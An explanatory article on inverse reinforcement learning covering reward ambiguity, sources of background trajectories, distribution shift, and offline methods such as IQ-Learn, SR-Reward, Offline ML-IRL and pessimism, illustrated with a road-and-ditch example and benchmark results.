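# Trajectory sampling and distribution shift in inverse reinforcement learning

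## What inverse reinforcement learning is and which trajectories it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number that measures how good each situation is, and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In the inverse problem, a program starts with recordings of someone doing a task well and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour the best way to act. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for it. Driving is a common motivation because hours of competent driving are easy to record, but few people could state exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign (an example from The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

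The expert is the agent whose behaviour the observer records, and the learner is the system trained on that record. A demonstration is one recorded trajectory of the expert, meaning the sequence of states it passed through and actions it took. A rollout is a trajectory produced by running a policy in an environment, a simulator or a learned model. Most methods fit a reward under which the demonstrations score higher than some other set of trajectories, called the background trajectories. The source of the background trajectories affects the learned reward, the behaviour that reward produces, the resources training needs and how dangerous training is.

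### A road and a ditch

Take a car that is either on the road or in the ditch. These are the two states. At each step the driver can go straight or swerve, which are the two actions. Going straight keeps the car on the road, swerving puts it in the ditch, and nothing gets it out again. The task lasts ten steps, so its horizon T is 10. The true reward is −1 for every step in the ditch and 0 for every step on the road. (The example is a variant of Cliff, a task in which one mistake traps the learner for good, from Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*.)

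A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The expert always goes straight and earns a total of 0. Suppose the learner has learned a slightly worse policy, which swerves with probability 0.1 at every step on the road. The two policies then have different visitation distributions, meaning that they visit the states with different frequencies. The expert spends all its time on the road, while the learner spends about 65% of its steps there and 35% in the ditch, for an expected total of about −3.5.

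The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action and then following a given policy. At the first step, swerving has a Q-value of −9 whoever drives afterwards, because the car stays in the ditch for the remaining nine steps. Going straight has a Q-value of 0 if the expert drives afterwards and about −2.9 if the learner does. Q-values therefore depend on the policy as well as the task.

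### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

If we see only the demonstrations and not the reward, several rewards could explain why the expert goes straight. The reward could be 0 on the road and −1 in the ditch, or 5 on the road and 3 in the ditch. It could even be 0 everywhere, since every policy would then be optimal.

Ng and Russell stated exactly which rewards pass, for tasks with finitely many states. Let R list the reward of each state, let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under the expert's action and Pₐ the same table for some other action a, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

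(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the expert's policy. The condition therefore requires only that the expert's action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. For the car, this means the road must be worth at least as much as the ditch, which is true for infinitely many pairs of numbers.

To choose among the candidate rewards, Ng and Russell maximised the margin between the Q-values of the expert's action and the next-best action, summed over states, minus a penalty for large rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of their paper, Vaidyanath explains that simply requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one would still allow rewards arbitrarily close to zero. If the penalty's weight is above a certain value, the fitted reward becomes zero. As Ng and Russell acknowledged,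 both the margin and the penalty are heuristics. The margin also depends on what would have happened had the expert acted otherwise, which the demonstrations do not show.

More demonstrations do not remove the ambiguity, because the reward is unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note. Whether this matters depends on how the reward will be used. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and showed that a learner can perform about as well as the expert without recovering the weights. If the learner accumulates each feature in the same amount as the expert, it earns the same total reward whatever the weights are. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone wants to use the reward in states that the expert never visited.

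### The sampled algorithm already needed rollouts

When the transition table is known, one can calculate the consequences of actions the expert did not take. Ng and Russell's third algorithm does not use the table. They designed it for the case they considered more realistic, in which the observer has only a finite set of the expert's trajectories.

Instead of the table, the method relies on simulated trajectories. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (Vaidyanath and Zhao, 2022) restates the assumption that one can simulate trajectories from the start state under the optimal policy or any other policy. The method also needs a procedure that finds an optimal policy for any reward. The method writes the reward as a weighted sum of state features, such as a car's speed, R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s), and then looks for the weights.

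1. Run a policy several times from the start state. For each feature, add up its discounted values along each trajectory, φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …, and average over the runs. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over random samples in place of an exact calculation.
2. Begin with the expert's policy and one random policy. By linear programming, find the weights that put the expert's estimated value as far above the random policy's as possible. Wherever the expert comes out lower, the shortfall counts double.
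3. Find a policy that is optimal for the resulting reward, run it, and add it to the set of rivals.
4. Fit the weights again, now against all the rivals, and repeat until the result is satisfactory.

The estimates in step 1 combine in the same way as the reward does, so the value of a policy is α₁ times its first average, plus α₂ times its second, and so on. One batch of runs is therefore enough to score a policy under every candidate reward, which keeps the amount of computation in the fitting step low.

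The algorithm's main burden is that each round solves a full reinforcement learning problem and then runs the resulting policy, which in early rounds is optimal for a wrong reward. In a simulator this takes computing time, but on a public road it could be dangerous. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the algorithm as an important first step but not very practical or efficient. Its structure has lasted, however. Every background trajectory is a rollout of a policy that the expert never followed, and the demonstrations determine the reward only in contrast with those rollouts.

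Some later methods required more knowledge of the environment. According to slides from Brown University, the method of Abbeel and Ng assumes that the transition probabilities are known well enough to solve the task for any given reward. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* says that many methods make the strong assumption that a model of the environment is either available in advance or can be learned accurately from the demonstrations. Maximum entropy methods replaced the margin with a probability model in which the expert is more likely to follow trajectories with higher reward, but they too need something to compare the demonstrations with.

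### The problem as a game

Write J(π, f) for the expected total reward that a policy π collects when the reward is f. The learner does not know the true reward, but it can prepare for the worst one in some class of candidates. It then looks for the policy that solves

minimise over learners, maximise over f: J(expert, f) − J(learner, f).

An adversary picks the reward on which the learner does worst relative to the expert, the learner adjusts its policy, and the adversary picks again. Ng and Russell's steps 2 to 4 alternate in the same way. If the true reward is in the class the adversary picks from, the learner's shortfall on it is at most the adversary's maximum, so a learner that drives the maximum to zero has matched the expert on the true reward. The learner can do this in the realizable case, where its policy class contains the expert's policy, because it can copy the expert. In the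 misspecified case, where the class doesn't contain the expert's policy, a gap may remain however long training lasts.

In the road example, suppose that candidate rewards depend only on the state and lie between −1 and 1. The adversary's best choice assigns +1 to the road and −1 to the ditch, for a gap of about 7, twice the true gap of 3.5. This reward is not the true one, and it doesn't have to be. The game's guarantee covers only the learner's performance in the environment where the game was played.

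### Three ways to write the gap

Swamy and colleagues wrote the performance gap between expert and learner as a sum in three ways. The three sums are equal, but they average over different trajectories, so a learner needs different data for each.

The *reward* form is the definition itself, the total reward along the expert's trajectories minus the total reward along the learner's. For the car it is 0 − (−3.5) = 3.5. Computing it requires rollouts of the learner, and new ones whenever the policy changes.

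The *off-policy Q* form uses only the expert's states. At each one, it takes the learner's Q-value for the expert's action and subtracts the average Q-value of the actions the learner might choose there. At the first step on the road this gives −2.9 − (−3.5), or about 0.6, and the ten steps again sum to 3.5. Demonstrations suffice because they supply the states, and the learner's policy gives its action probabilities. Behaviour cloning, which fits a policy directly to the demonstrated actions without inferring a reward, uses the same data. But the learner's Q-values are unknown when the reward is hidden, so the learner has to guard against a whole class of possible Q-functions. Swamy and colleagues point out that this class can be far more complex than the class of rewards, since it must reflect both how the environment works and the choices of any policy.

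The *on-policy Q* form uses the learner's states and the expert's Q-values. At each state the learner reaches, it measures how much worse the learner's action is than the expert's would be, assuming the expert takes over afterwards. The gap is 7 for a swerve at step 3, 2 for a swerve at step 8, and 0 for any action in the ditch. Averaged over the learner's runs, the gap is again 3.5. This form needs rollouts as well as an expert who can be asked what they would do in any state the learner reaches.

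The three forms differ once the learner makes small errors. Let ε be the learner's distance from solving the game, measured per step and on the same scale for all three. In the table, O(·) means the gap grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets, and Ω(·) means that in some task it grows at least that fast.

| Form of the gap | Data needed | Worst case is at most | Some task reaches |
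|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Demonstrations and learner rollouts | O(εT) | Ω(εT) |
| Off-policy Q | Demonstrations only | O(εT²) | Ω(εT²) |
| On-policy Q | Learner rollouts and a queryable expert | O(εHT) | Ω(εT) |

The off-policy row has an extra factor of T because Q-values can be larger than rewards. A reward lies between −1 and 1, while a Q-value sums the rewards over the rest of the task, so it can lie anywhere between −T and T. An error of ε on the common scale is therefore T times larger in Q-values than in rewards. Summing over T steps gives a bound of 2εT² instead of 2εT.

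The car example shows this concretely. If the learner swerves with probability p at the first step only, and drives perfectly afterwards if it is still on the road, its expected loss is 9p. Comparing its choices with the demonstrations gives a mismatch with probability p at one step out of ten, or 0.1p per step on average, so the loss is ninety times the measured error. Running the learner and comparing rewards gives an average difference of 0.9p per step, because this measure includes the nine steps in the ditch, so the loss is only ten times the measured error. The same mechanism produces compounding error, in which loss grows more than proportionally with the length of the task because one mistake leads to states where more mistakes or losses follow.

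In the on-policy row, H is what Swamy and colleagues call the recoverability constant. It is the most that a single action can differ in value from the expert's choice when the expert takes over afterwards. Roughly, it is the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake. Even the expert cannot get out of the ditch, so in that example H grows with T, and the guarantee is of the same order as the one for demonstrations alone. If a tow truck put the car back on the road after one step, H would be a small constant however long the trip, and the bound would grow only in proportion to T.

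These results are strong in that they hold for any algorithm that plays the game in question and do not depend on the number of states. However, they are worst-case results that assume a realizable learner and a procedure that comes within ε of solving the game, and reaching the same ε can take different amounts of effort in different games. Swamy and colleagues describe matching rewards as the harder problem with the stronger guarantee, because it can detect differences in which states the learner and the expert visit, while the off-policy comparison detects only differences in what they do in the expert's states. The table alone is not enough to decide whether rollouts are worthwhile.

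### Distribution shift, coverage and the InitShift task

The careful driver's demonstrations contain no ditch, but the learner spends a third of its time in one. Distribution shift is a difference of this kind between the states in the training data and the states the deployed policy visits. Coverage is the degree to which a set of trajectories includes the states a given policy visits and the actions it takes. The demonstrations cover the expert's policy completely but the learner's only in part.

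In the car's case, the learner's own mistakes cause the shift. The shift can also arise without any mistake, as in InitShift, a task from *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic environments that each isolate one kind of failure. InitShift is a binary tree of depth two. State 0 is the root, states 1 and 2 are its left and right branches, and states 3 to 6 are the leaves. Action 0 goes left and action 1 goes right. Leaf 3 gives a reward of +1, leaves 4 and 5 give −1, and leaf 6 gives +2. The expert starts at the root and goes right twice to reach leaf 6. The learner starts at state 1, from which it can reach only leaves 3 and 4.

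Every demonstration follows the path 0, 2, 6, so we can infer that leaf 6 is at least as good as the other leaves. If the rewards of leaves 3 and 4 were swapped, the expert's behaviour would still be optimal and the demonstrations would fit the swapped reward exactly as well as the true one, but the learner's best action would be reversed. More demonstrations from the root would only repeat the same path.

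Freire and colleagues ran a range of common algorithms on the task, with 15 random seeds each, and every method that learned from demonstrations failed. Those that assigned rewards to state-action pairs did worse than chance. The expert had only taken action 1, so these methods assigned a high reward to action 1, which takes the learner to leaf 4 and a true reward of −1, while choosing at random would earn 0 on average. Methods that assigned rewards to states alone performed near chance. Only one method succeeded, and it did so easily. It learned its reward from comparisons between pairs of trajectories generated during training, some of which reached leaves 3 and 4.

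Several of the methods failed even though they had rollouts. The adversarial ones, which train a classifier to tell the learner's trajectories from the expert's, ran the learner from its own start state throughout. The maximum entropy ones planned with the task's full transition table. Both kinds could find out where each action leads but had no evidence about which leaf was better. The successful method had that evidence because the experimenters gave it comparisons computed from the true reward, which were always correct. Human comparisons would be less reliable. InitShift is also an extreme case by design, with no overlap between the expert's path and the learner's options. The bounds of Swamy and colleagues do not apply to it because they assume that the learner and the expert start from the same distribution of states.

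### Four kinds of access

The trajectories a learner can obtain depend on its access to the environment, and papers differ widely in the access they assume.

With *fixed data*, the learner has the demonstrations and perhaps some other recorded trajectories, but cannot collect more. Of the three forms of the gap, only the off-policy Q form is then directly available. The learner may fit a model of the environment to the data and generate rollouts from it, but the model is reliable only where the data have coverage.

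With *runs from the usual start*, the learner can execute a policy from the task's ordinary starting state and observe the result, as the sampled algorithm of 2000 assumed. This makes the reward form available. Learning can still be slow, because the learner must reach a late state before it can observe what happens there. In Branching, another task from Freire and colleagues, the learner must make ten correct two-way choices in a row, and a learner that acts at random reaches the goal about once in a thousand runs.

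A *reset* removes the wait by placing the learner directly in a chosen state. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) studies a learner that has a finite set of truncated expert trajectories and cannot ask the expert for more, a setting the paper describes as realistic. The learner also has a much stronger form of access, an oracle that returns a sampled next state for any state-action pair. This amounts to a reset to any state, one step at a time, which many simulators can provide but a physical car on a real road cannot.

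With *known dynamics*, the learner has all the transition probabilities, so it can calculate any policy's visitation distribution, and its Q-values under any candidate reward, without running the policy.

Each kind of access includes the ones before it, at least in principle, because a learner that knows the dynamics can simulate a reset, and one that can reset can start from the usual state. Access to the expert is separate. A learner with a perfect simulator may still be unable to query the expert, and InitShift shows that the simulator does not make up for this.

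Researchers disagree about where the trajectories should come from, and their positions fall into five groups. The first holds that recorded data should be enough, provided the learner is conservative about states outside the data. The second wants fresh rollouts of the learner's current policy, so that the reward is fitted to the mistakes the learner makes. The third perturbs policies or demonstrations to obtain trajectories that are worse than the expert's in known ways. The fourth resets the learner to states the expert visited, or mixes expert data into its training, which avoids much of the search. The fifth holds that people need to judge some states, and that the learner should choose which ones to show them.

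## The case for using recorded data only

Hospitals hold years of treatment records and car companies hold years of driving logs, but neither can let a half-trained program experiment on patients or in traffic. Some researchers therefore study offline inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward, and a policy that does well on it, from a fixed set of recordings, without running the learner in the environment or asking the expert anything more. In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) rule out online trial and error for clinical decisions and autonomous driving. In *SR-Reward*, Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025) note that exploration can be costly or unsafe in robotics and healthcare.

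Besides necessity, there are two reasons to use recorded data only. First, the learner has to imitate one expert, who visits only a small part of the state space. If the aim is to drive as a careful driver does, the log of that person's driving need not include every way of ending up in a ditch. Second, training can be simpler with a fixed data set. Azad and colleagues describe the adversarial training of reward and policy in rollout-based methods as prone to instability.

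### Behaviour cloning

The simplest offline method is behaviour cloning. It treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action there as the correct output, and looks for the policy π that minimises

average over recorded states s of ℓ(π(s), expert's action in s).

Here ℓ is an ordinary prediction loss, such as the squared difference between two steering angles. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) call behaviour cloning a compelling practical option because it needs no data beyond the demonstrations.

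This loss counts mistakes only in recorded states, so the total reward the cloned policy loses can grow with the square of the horizon. The method also ignores the order of steps, so shuffling them within each demonstration would not change the result.

Recordings can also misrepresent the expert's own behavior, a problem that Seo and colleagues examine. Suppose that cameras in different rooms of a building run at different frame rates. The expert's action in each recorded frame is still correct, but some rooms make up a much larger share of the data set than of the expert's time. A policy trained on this data may perform poorly in rooms where the expert spends many steps but relatively few frames are recorded. Methods that match the learner's visitation distribution to the recorded one have the same problem because they aim to match the biased frequencies.

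Their remedy, DrilDICE, prepares for the worst set of frequencies within limits. Writing C(s) for the policy's loss in state s, it solves

minimise over policies, maximise over d: average of C(s) under d − α × (distance of d from the data).

DrilDICE's adversary may choose only a distribution that some policy could produce in the environment, which stops it from placing all the weight on one difficult state. In practice, DrilDICE multiplies each recorded step by a weight. This can correct for states that appear too often or too rarely in the recordings, but it cannot add states that the recordings lack.

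### IQ-Learn: a reward without rollouts

Each recorded step contains a state, an action and the next state. Behaviour cloning discards the next state, although it is evidence of how the environment works. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) uses the next state to learn Q-values, stored in a table or network, that determine both a policy and a reward.

The method assumes that the policy earns a bonus for randomness, as maximum entropy methods do. The best policy then chooses action a in state s with probability

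π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b),

where the sum runs over all the actions b. The soft value of a state is the logarithm of that sum, V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s,b). It is a smoothed version of the largest Q-value: if the two actions on the road have Q-values of 0 and −5, the soft value is about 0.007.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, one starts with the reward and works out the Q-values from it. Garg and colleagues reverse this:

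r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ × (expected V(s′)),

where s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. In words, the reward of an action is what the action is worth in total, minus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Garg and colleagues prove that each set of Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward and the reverse. A search over rewards can therefore become a search over Q-values, and since the Q-values also give the policy, the inner step of solving a reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward disappears.

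The game between expert and learner still seems to need rollouts, because it compares the reward along the expert's trajectories with the reward along the learner's. Substituting the formula for r removes this need. The learner's expected reward, including its randomness bonus, becomes the expectation of

[V(s₀) − γV(s₁)] + γ[V(s₁) − γV(s₂)] + γ²[V(s₂) − γV(s₃)] + …

Every term after V(s₀) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes to V(s₀), the soft value of the starting state. This cancellation does not depend on who chose the actions. If the expert and learner start from the same distribution of states, the sum therefore has the same average along both sets of trajectories, and the learner's term in the objective can be calculated from the expert's recordings. Garg and colleagues found that using only the recorded starting states led to overfitting, so they average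 V(s) − γV(s′) over all the recorded steps.

With a penalty on squared rewards, the offline version of IQ-Learn minimises

−average[Q(s,a) − V(s)] + (1/4α) × average[(Q(s,a) − γ × expected V(s′))²],

with both averages taken over the expert's recorded steps and α setting the strength of the penalty. By the formula for the policy, Q(s,a) − V(s) equals log π(a|s). The first term is therefore the usual behaviour cloning loss, which makes the expert's actions likely. All that the offline method adds is the second term, which keeps the implied reward small along recorded steps and so ties the Q-values of one state to the value of the next.

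The addition makes a difference in practice. Garg and colleagues trained a learner on one demonstration of CartPole, in which a cart must balance a pole. The learner converged with γ at 0.99, but when γ was 0, which removes the link between successive states, training was unstable and its returns fell sharply. They also compared offline IQ-Learn with behaviour cloning and three other offline methods on three small control tasks, using between 1 and 15 demonstrations and ten random seeds. From a single demonstration, IQ-Learn reached expert performance on Acrobot and came close on CartPole. The paper's better-known results, on simulated robots and Atari games, come from an online version that interacts with the environment, so they do not support the case for recorded data.

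### Which Q-values the demonstrations fix

The offline loss contains only the expert's states and the states that follow them. At each recorded step, it constrains the Q-value of the expert's action and the soft values of the states before and after that action. Actions the expert didn't take affect the loss only through the sum inside V(s). If the expert always drives straight on some stretch of road, the loss depends on the combined weight of braking and swerving there, so lowering one while raising the other can leave the loss unchanged. The learner can infer that both are worse than driving straight, but not which is worse. The loss does not constrain the Q-values of states that never appear in the recordings.

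If the trip in the road and ditch example is treated as endless and γ is 0.99, training on the careful driver's record might end with Q-values of 0 for going straight and −5 for swerving, so that the learner swerves less than once in a hundred steps. The implied reward for swerving is then −5 − 0.99 × V(ditch). Neither the data nor any term in the loss constrains V(ditch), which a neural network will fill in by extrapolating from the road. If the untrained Q-values in the ditch are both 0, its soft value is about 0.7 and the implied reward for swerving is −5.7. If the network instead gives the ditch a value of −10, the implied reward is +4.9. The policy on the road is the same in both cases and the data fit equally well, but someone who extracted the reward for use elsewhere would get a heavy penalty for swerving in the first case and a positive reward for it in the second.

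Ng and Russell's condition leads to the same conclusion because it depends on which states the expert's untaken actions would reach. If the car would stay on the road after swerving, even a reward function that assigned a high value to the ditch would be compatible with the expert's behaviour, because no action would reach the ditch. A fixed set of demonstrations alone is therefore compatible with more reward functions than the same demonstrations combined with known dynamics.

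Garg and colleagues report high correlations between learned and true rewards, from 0.99 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, down to 0.67 on Pong. These figures do not conflict with the analysis above, because both tasks are online. Also, they describe the Hopper result as comparing total rewards per episode, which can agree closely even when the rewards of rarely visited states are wrong.

### The lunar lander that starts somewhere else

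Garg and colleagues directly tested what happens outside the recorded states. In LunarLander, a spacecraft normally appears near the top centre of the screen and has to land on a pad. They kept the expert's demonstrations from this standard version and moved the learner's starting point to the top left corner.

The offline learner failed, and the lander typically flew out of the frame, moving seemingly at random. The authors explain that the offline method has no information that the starting point has changed and cannot explore to correct for it. The derivation above also fails in this case, because the telescoping identity lets the expert's recordings stand in for the learner's only if the two share a starting distribution, and here they do not.

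With access to the environment, the learner recovered. It first moved the lander sideways to the top centre, where the demonstrations begin, and then copied the expert's landing, for an average return of 250 from ten demonstrations. However, Garg and colleagues changed two things between the runs. They let the learner explore, and they applied the penalty on rewards to the learner's states as well as the expert's. They found that the wider penalty helped because it made the implied reward generalise beyond the expert's states. The test therefore does not separate the effect of new experience from the effect of the wider penalty, though applying the penalty to the learner's states requires learner rollouts.

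They also tried a robot arm that must reach a target whose position changes in every episode. The expert scores about 990.

| Demonstrations | IQ-Learn offline | IQ-Learn online |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 271 |
| 5 | 120 | 485 |
| 10 | 211 | 545 |
| 20 | 325 | 735 |

The offline scores rise with the number of demonstrations, since each one shows a new target. With 20 demonstrations, the offline learner scored the same as behaviour cloning did with 50. This saves expert time, but both methods scored only a third of what the expert did.

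### SR-Reward: rewarding what the expert does often

In more recent work, Azad and colleagues build a reward from how often the expert visits each state and action, instead of searching for a reward that explains the expert's choices. They assume that experts spend their time in states that matter.

They learn a list of numbers M(s,a), called a successor representation, which satisfies

M(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γM(s′,a′),

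where φ(s,a) lists features of the state together with the action, and s′ and a′ are the next recorded state and action. Each entry in M estimates how much of one feature the expert will accumulate from this point on. These are the same discounted feature sums that Ng and Russell's sampled algorithm averaged over rollouts, but here a network learns them from recorded steps. The reward is the length of M, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which Azad and colleagues interpret as a count of the expert's visits. Any standard offline reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy on it.

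Networks tend to give overly high values to inputs unlike their training data, and a reward with this fault would draw the policy away from the demonstrations. To prevent this, Azad and colleagues add random noise to recorded states and actions and train the network to give each altered pair a reward that shrinks exponentially with its distance from the original. The correction works only near the demonstrations, and they acknowledge that rewards can still be too high further out, so they recommend the method for offline use, where the learner does not explore.

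Azad and colleagues tested SR-Reward with two offline algorithms, on eight simulated tasks where a score of 100 matches the expert and on three robot manipulation tasks whose recordings include no true reward. On walking and running robots, the policies trained with SR-Reward were about as good as behaviour cloning. With SparseQL, for example, they scored 106 against 105 on HalfCheetah and 82 against 86 on Ant. They did better than behaviour cloning on harder manipulation tasks, scoring 104 against 77 for opening a door with a simulated hand, 71 against 51 for stacking cubes and 52 against 20 for turning a tap. SR-Reward even beat the true reward by 117 to 71 on a hammering task, and Azad and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard it is to design rewards by hand.

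These scores depend on more than recorded data, however. During each training run, the experimenters tested the policy every 10,000 steps with 25 live rollouts and kept the version with the highest average return. Over a million steps, that adds up to 2,500 live rollouts. A hospital with only its records could not have chosen a version this way, although the reported scores are fair estimates of the chosen version's performance because they come from 50 fresh rollouts. The central assumption also has limits. A driver may spend much of a trip waiting at red lights, and a reward based on frequency overvalues the waiting.

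### Adding other recordings and a learned model

Demonstrations of good driving don't show where the untaken actions would have led. Other recordings can, even those made by non-expert people or programs. One log of a clumsy driver swerving into a ditch shows that swerving leads there, even without a label marking the result as bad.

Zeng and colleagues use such recordings in a two-stage method they call Offline ML-IRL. It takes the expert's demonstrations and a larger set of transitions from any source. Each transition consists of a state, an action and the next state.

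1. Fit a model of the dynamics to the transitions. In the experiments this is an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts the next state along with its own uncertainty. A penalty U(s,a) lowers the payoff of any state and action for which the ensemble's predicted uncertainty is large.
2. Fit the reward on two levels. On the lower level, find the policy that maximises the candidate reward plus the penalty plus a randomness bonus, inside the learned model. On the upper level, adjust the reward so that this policy makes the expert's recorded actions as likely as possible.

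As usual, the upper-level adjustment raises the reward along the expert's trajectories and lowers it along trajectories that the current policy generates in the learned model. The background trajectories are therefore still rollouts, but simulated ones. To save computation, the method alternates one policy improvement with one reward update instead of solving the lower-level problem completely each time.

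A theorem by Zeng and colleagues gives the argument about the expert's small part of the world a precise form. They optimise a convenient approximation to the likelihood of the expert's actions, and show that its error is at most a constant times

average over the expert's states and actions of |true next-state probabilities − modelled ones|.

The average covers only the expert's visits, so model errors elsewhere do not affect the bound. When the number of states is finite, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of n × m / ε² transitions (times a logarithmic factor), where n is the number of state-action pairs the expert visits and m is the number of states it visits. Each of those pairs must appear often enough, but the size of the rest of the environment does not affect how many transitions are needed. According to Zeng and colleagues, earlier theory on offline imitation by Chang and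 colleagues, who introduced the MILO method in 2021, also showed that partial coverage is enough to learn a good policy.

The theorem applies to rewards that are weighted sums of features and to experts whose behaviour the method can represent. Under these conditions, it guarantees that the learned policy's action probabilities are close to the expert's on average over the states the expert visits, which is also the aim of behaviour cloning. It does not cover the policy's choices after it has left those states. The additional transitions ought to help most there, so the evidence for that benefit has to come from experiments.

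### What the broader data bought

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots with two kinds of recordings. The "medium" recordings come from a half-competent policy, and the "medium-expert" recordings also include transitions from an expert-level policy. The table gives average returns over six random seeds, with five expert demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. ValueDICE is an offline imitation method that matches visitation distributions. CLARE, published in 2023, is another inverse method that uses a learned model.

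| Robot and recordings | Offline ML-IRL | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 | 3,512 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 3,512 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 7,641 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 12,175 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 | 12,175 |
| Walker2d, medium | 3,989 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237 | 5,384 |
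| Walker2d, medium-expert | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 960 | 5,384 |

The advantage is large on HalfCheetah and even larger with a single demonstration, where behaviour cloning's score falls to about 2,800 while Offline ML-IRL with medium recordings stays near 7,700. This is good evidence that ordinary recordings can replace some expert demonstrations. On Hopper with medium recordings, however, Offline ML-IRL came last, and did so again with ten demonstrations.

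The comparison also does not separate the quality of the method from the quantity of its data. Behaviour cloning and ValueDICE used only the demonstrations, so their scores do not change between types of recording. The new method did best when its recordings included transitions from an expert-level policy, as the coverage theorem predicts, but organisations that lack demonstrations may lack such recordings too.

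CLARE's low scores need some care, because they come from Zeng and colleagues' own runs of the published code. Their explanation is that CLARE, though also conservative, trains the policy to match the visitation distribution of all the recorded data together, so the policy copies mediocre behaviour if most of the data come from it. The Walker2d scores fit this explanation. With medium-expert recordings, CLARE's score rose from 549 with one demonstration to 3,246 with ten, as the share of expert data grew. Zeng and colleagues left IQ-Learn out of the comparison because they found its performance unstable.

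### Pessimism

All these methods have to keep the learner from relying on guesses about unfamiliar states. The usual solution is pessimism, which means penalising states and actions on which there is little data, so that the learner avoids them. Methods differ in where they apply it. Offline ML-IRL includes the penalty in the learned model's payoff, following MOPO, an algorithm for offline reinforcement learning with a known reward. MOReL, a related algorithm, ends an imagined rollout once uncertainty passes a threshold, and COMBO lowers the estimated values of state-action pairs outside the data. SR-Reward lowers the reward itself near the demonstrations.

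Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that pessimism should be applied to Q-values. Their example is a deep binary tree in which the expert always turns left and only the leftmost leaf has a reward. While the reward is still being fitted, a candidate reward function may place a spurious reward on another leaf, and an ordinary learner would have to search exponentially many leaves in the tree's depth to find it. A pessimistic learner gives every right turn the lowest possible Q-value because the data contain no right turns, so it goes left without searching. Low rewards on the other leaves would not have this effect, since the learner would still have to visit those leaves to discover that their rewards were low.

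This is a strong argument for pessimism, which Wu and colleagues use to reduce the number of rollouts, but they do not conclude that recorded data are sufficient. They hold that fully offline imitation necessarily suffers from compounding errors, and their method runs the learner in every round to fit the reward and to collect examples of recovery from small mistakes.

Pessimism helps the driver stay on the road, where the familiar action is also the right one, but it may not help the driver return after leaving it. If a gust of wind pushes the car onto a verge that isn't in the recorded data, every action there is unfamiliar. If those actions all carry similar penalties, the driver can't use the penalties to tell which one leads back.

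In inverse reinforcement learning, the penalty can also distort the learned reward. Offline ML-IRL fits the reward so that the reward and the penalty together account for the expert's behaviour. If the expert drives along a stretch that the other recordings barely cover, the penalty there is large, and the fitted reward may have to rise to compensate. Anyone who later uses the reward without the penalty would then overvalue that stretch.

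### How a policy exploits a learned model

A learned model is most likely to be wrong where it had little data, and training a policy inside the model tends to push the policy there. If a model of a maze mistakenly lets the agent pass through a wall, training will favour the route through the wall because it reaches the goal sooner. The policy then scores well in the model but fails in the real maze. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) call this model exploitation in *RENEW*. When the background trajectories come from the model, it also affects the reward. The update lowers the reward along routes that no real learner could take, so the reward adapts to the model's mistakes instead of the learner's.

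Pessimism limits exploitation by keeping the policy away from uncertain regions, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that it also gives up much of a model's purpose, which is to go beyond the data. They propose to repair the model instead, by showing a person two short imagined sequences and asking which looks more physically realistic. People can do this without expertise in the task, since almost anyone notices an object passing through a wall.

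Let ℓ(σ) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a sequence σ. RENEW assumes that a person prefers σ₀ to σ₁ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀))),

and adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences likely. Methods that learn a reward from human preferences use the same formula with the reward in place of ℓ. The change matters because people who judged success at the task might prefer the shortcut through the wall, and so reinforce the error.

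One preference label contains little information about a whole dynamics model. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained small models from preferences alone, they needed about a million labels to reach errors comparable to those from 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a model trained on recorded data and collects labels where an ensemble of models disagrees most. In 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 of these labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number spread evenly over the maze raised it to 93.2%. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 evenly spread labels made the original model worse, while labels aimed at uncertain states reduced its error by about a third.

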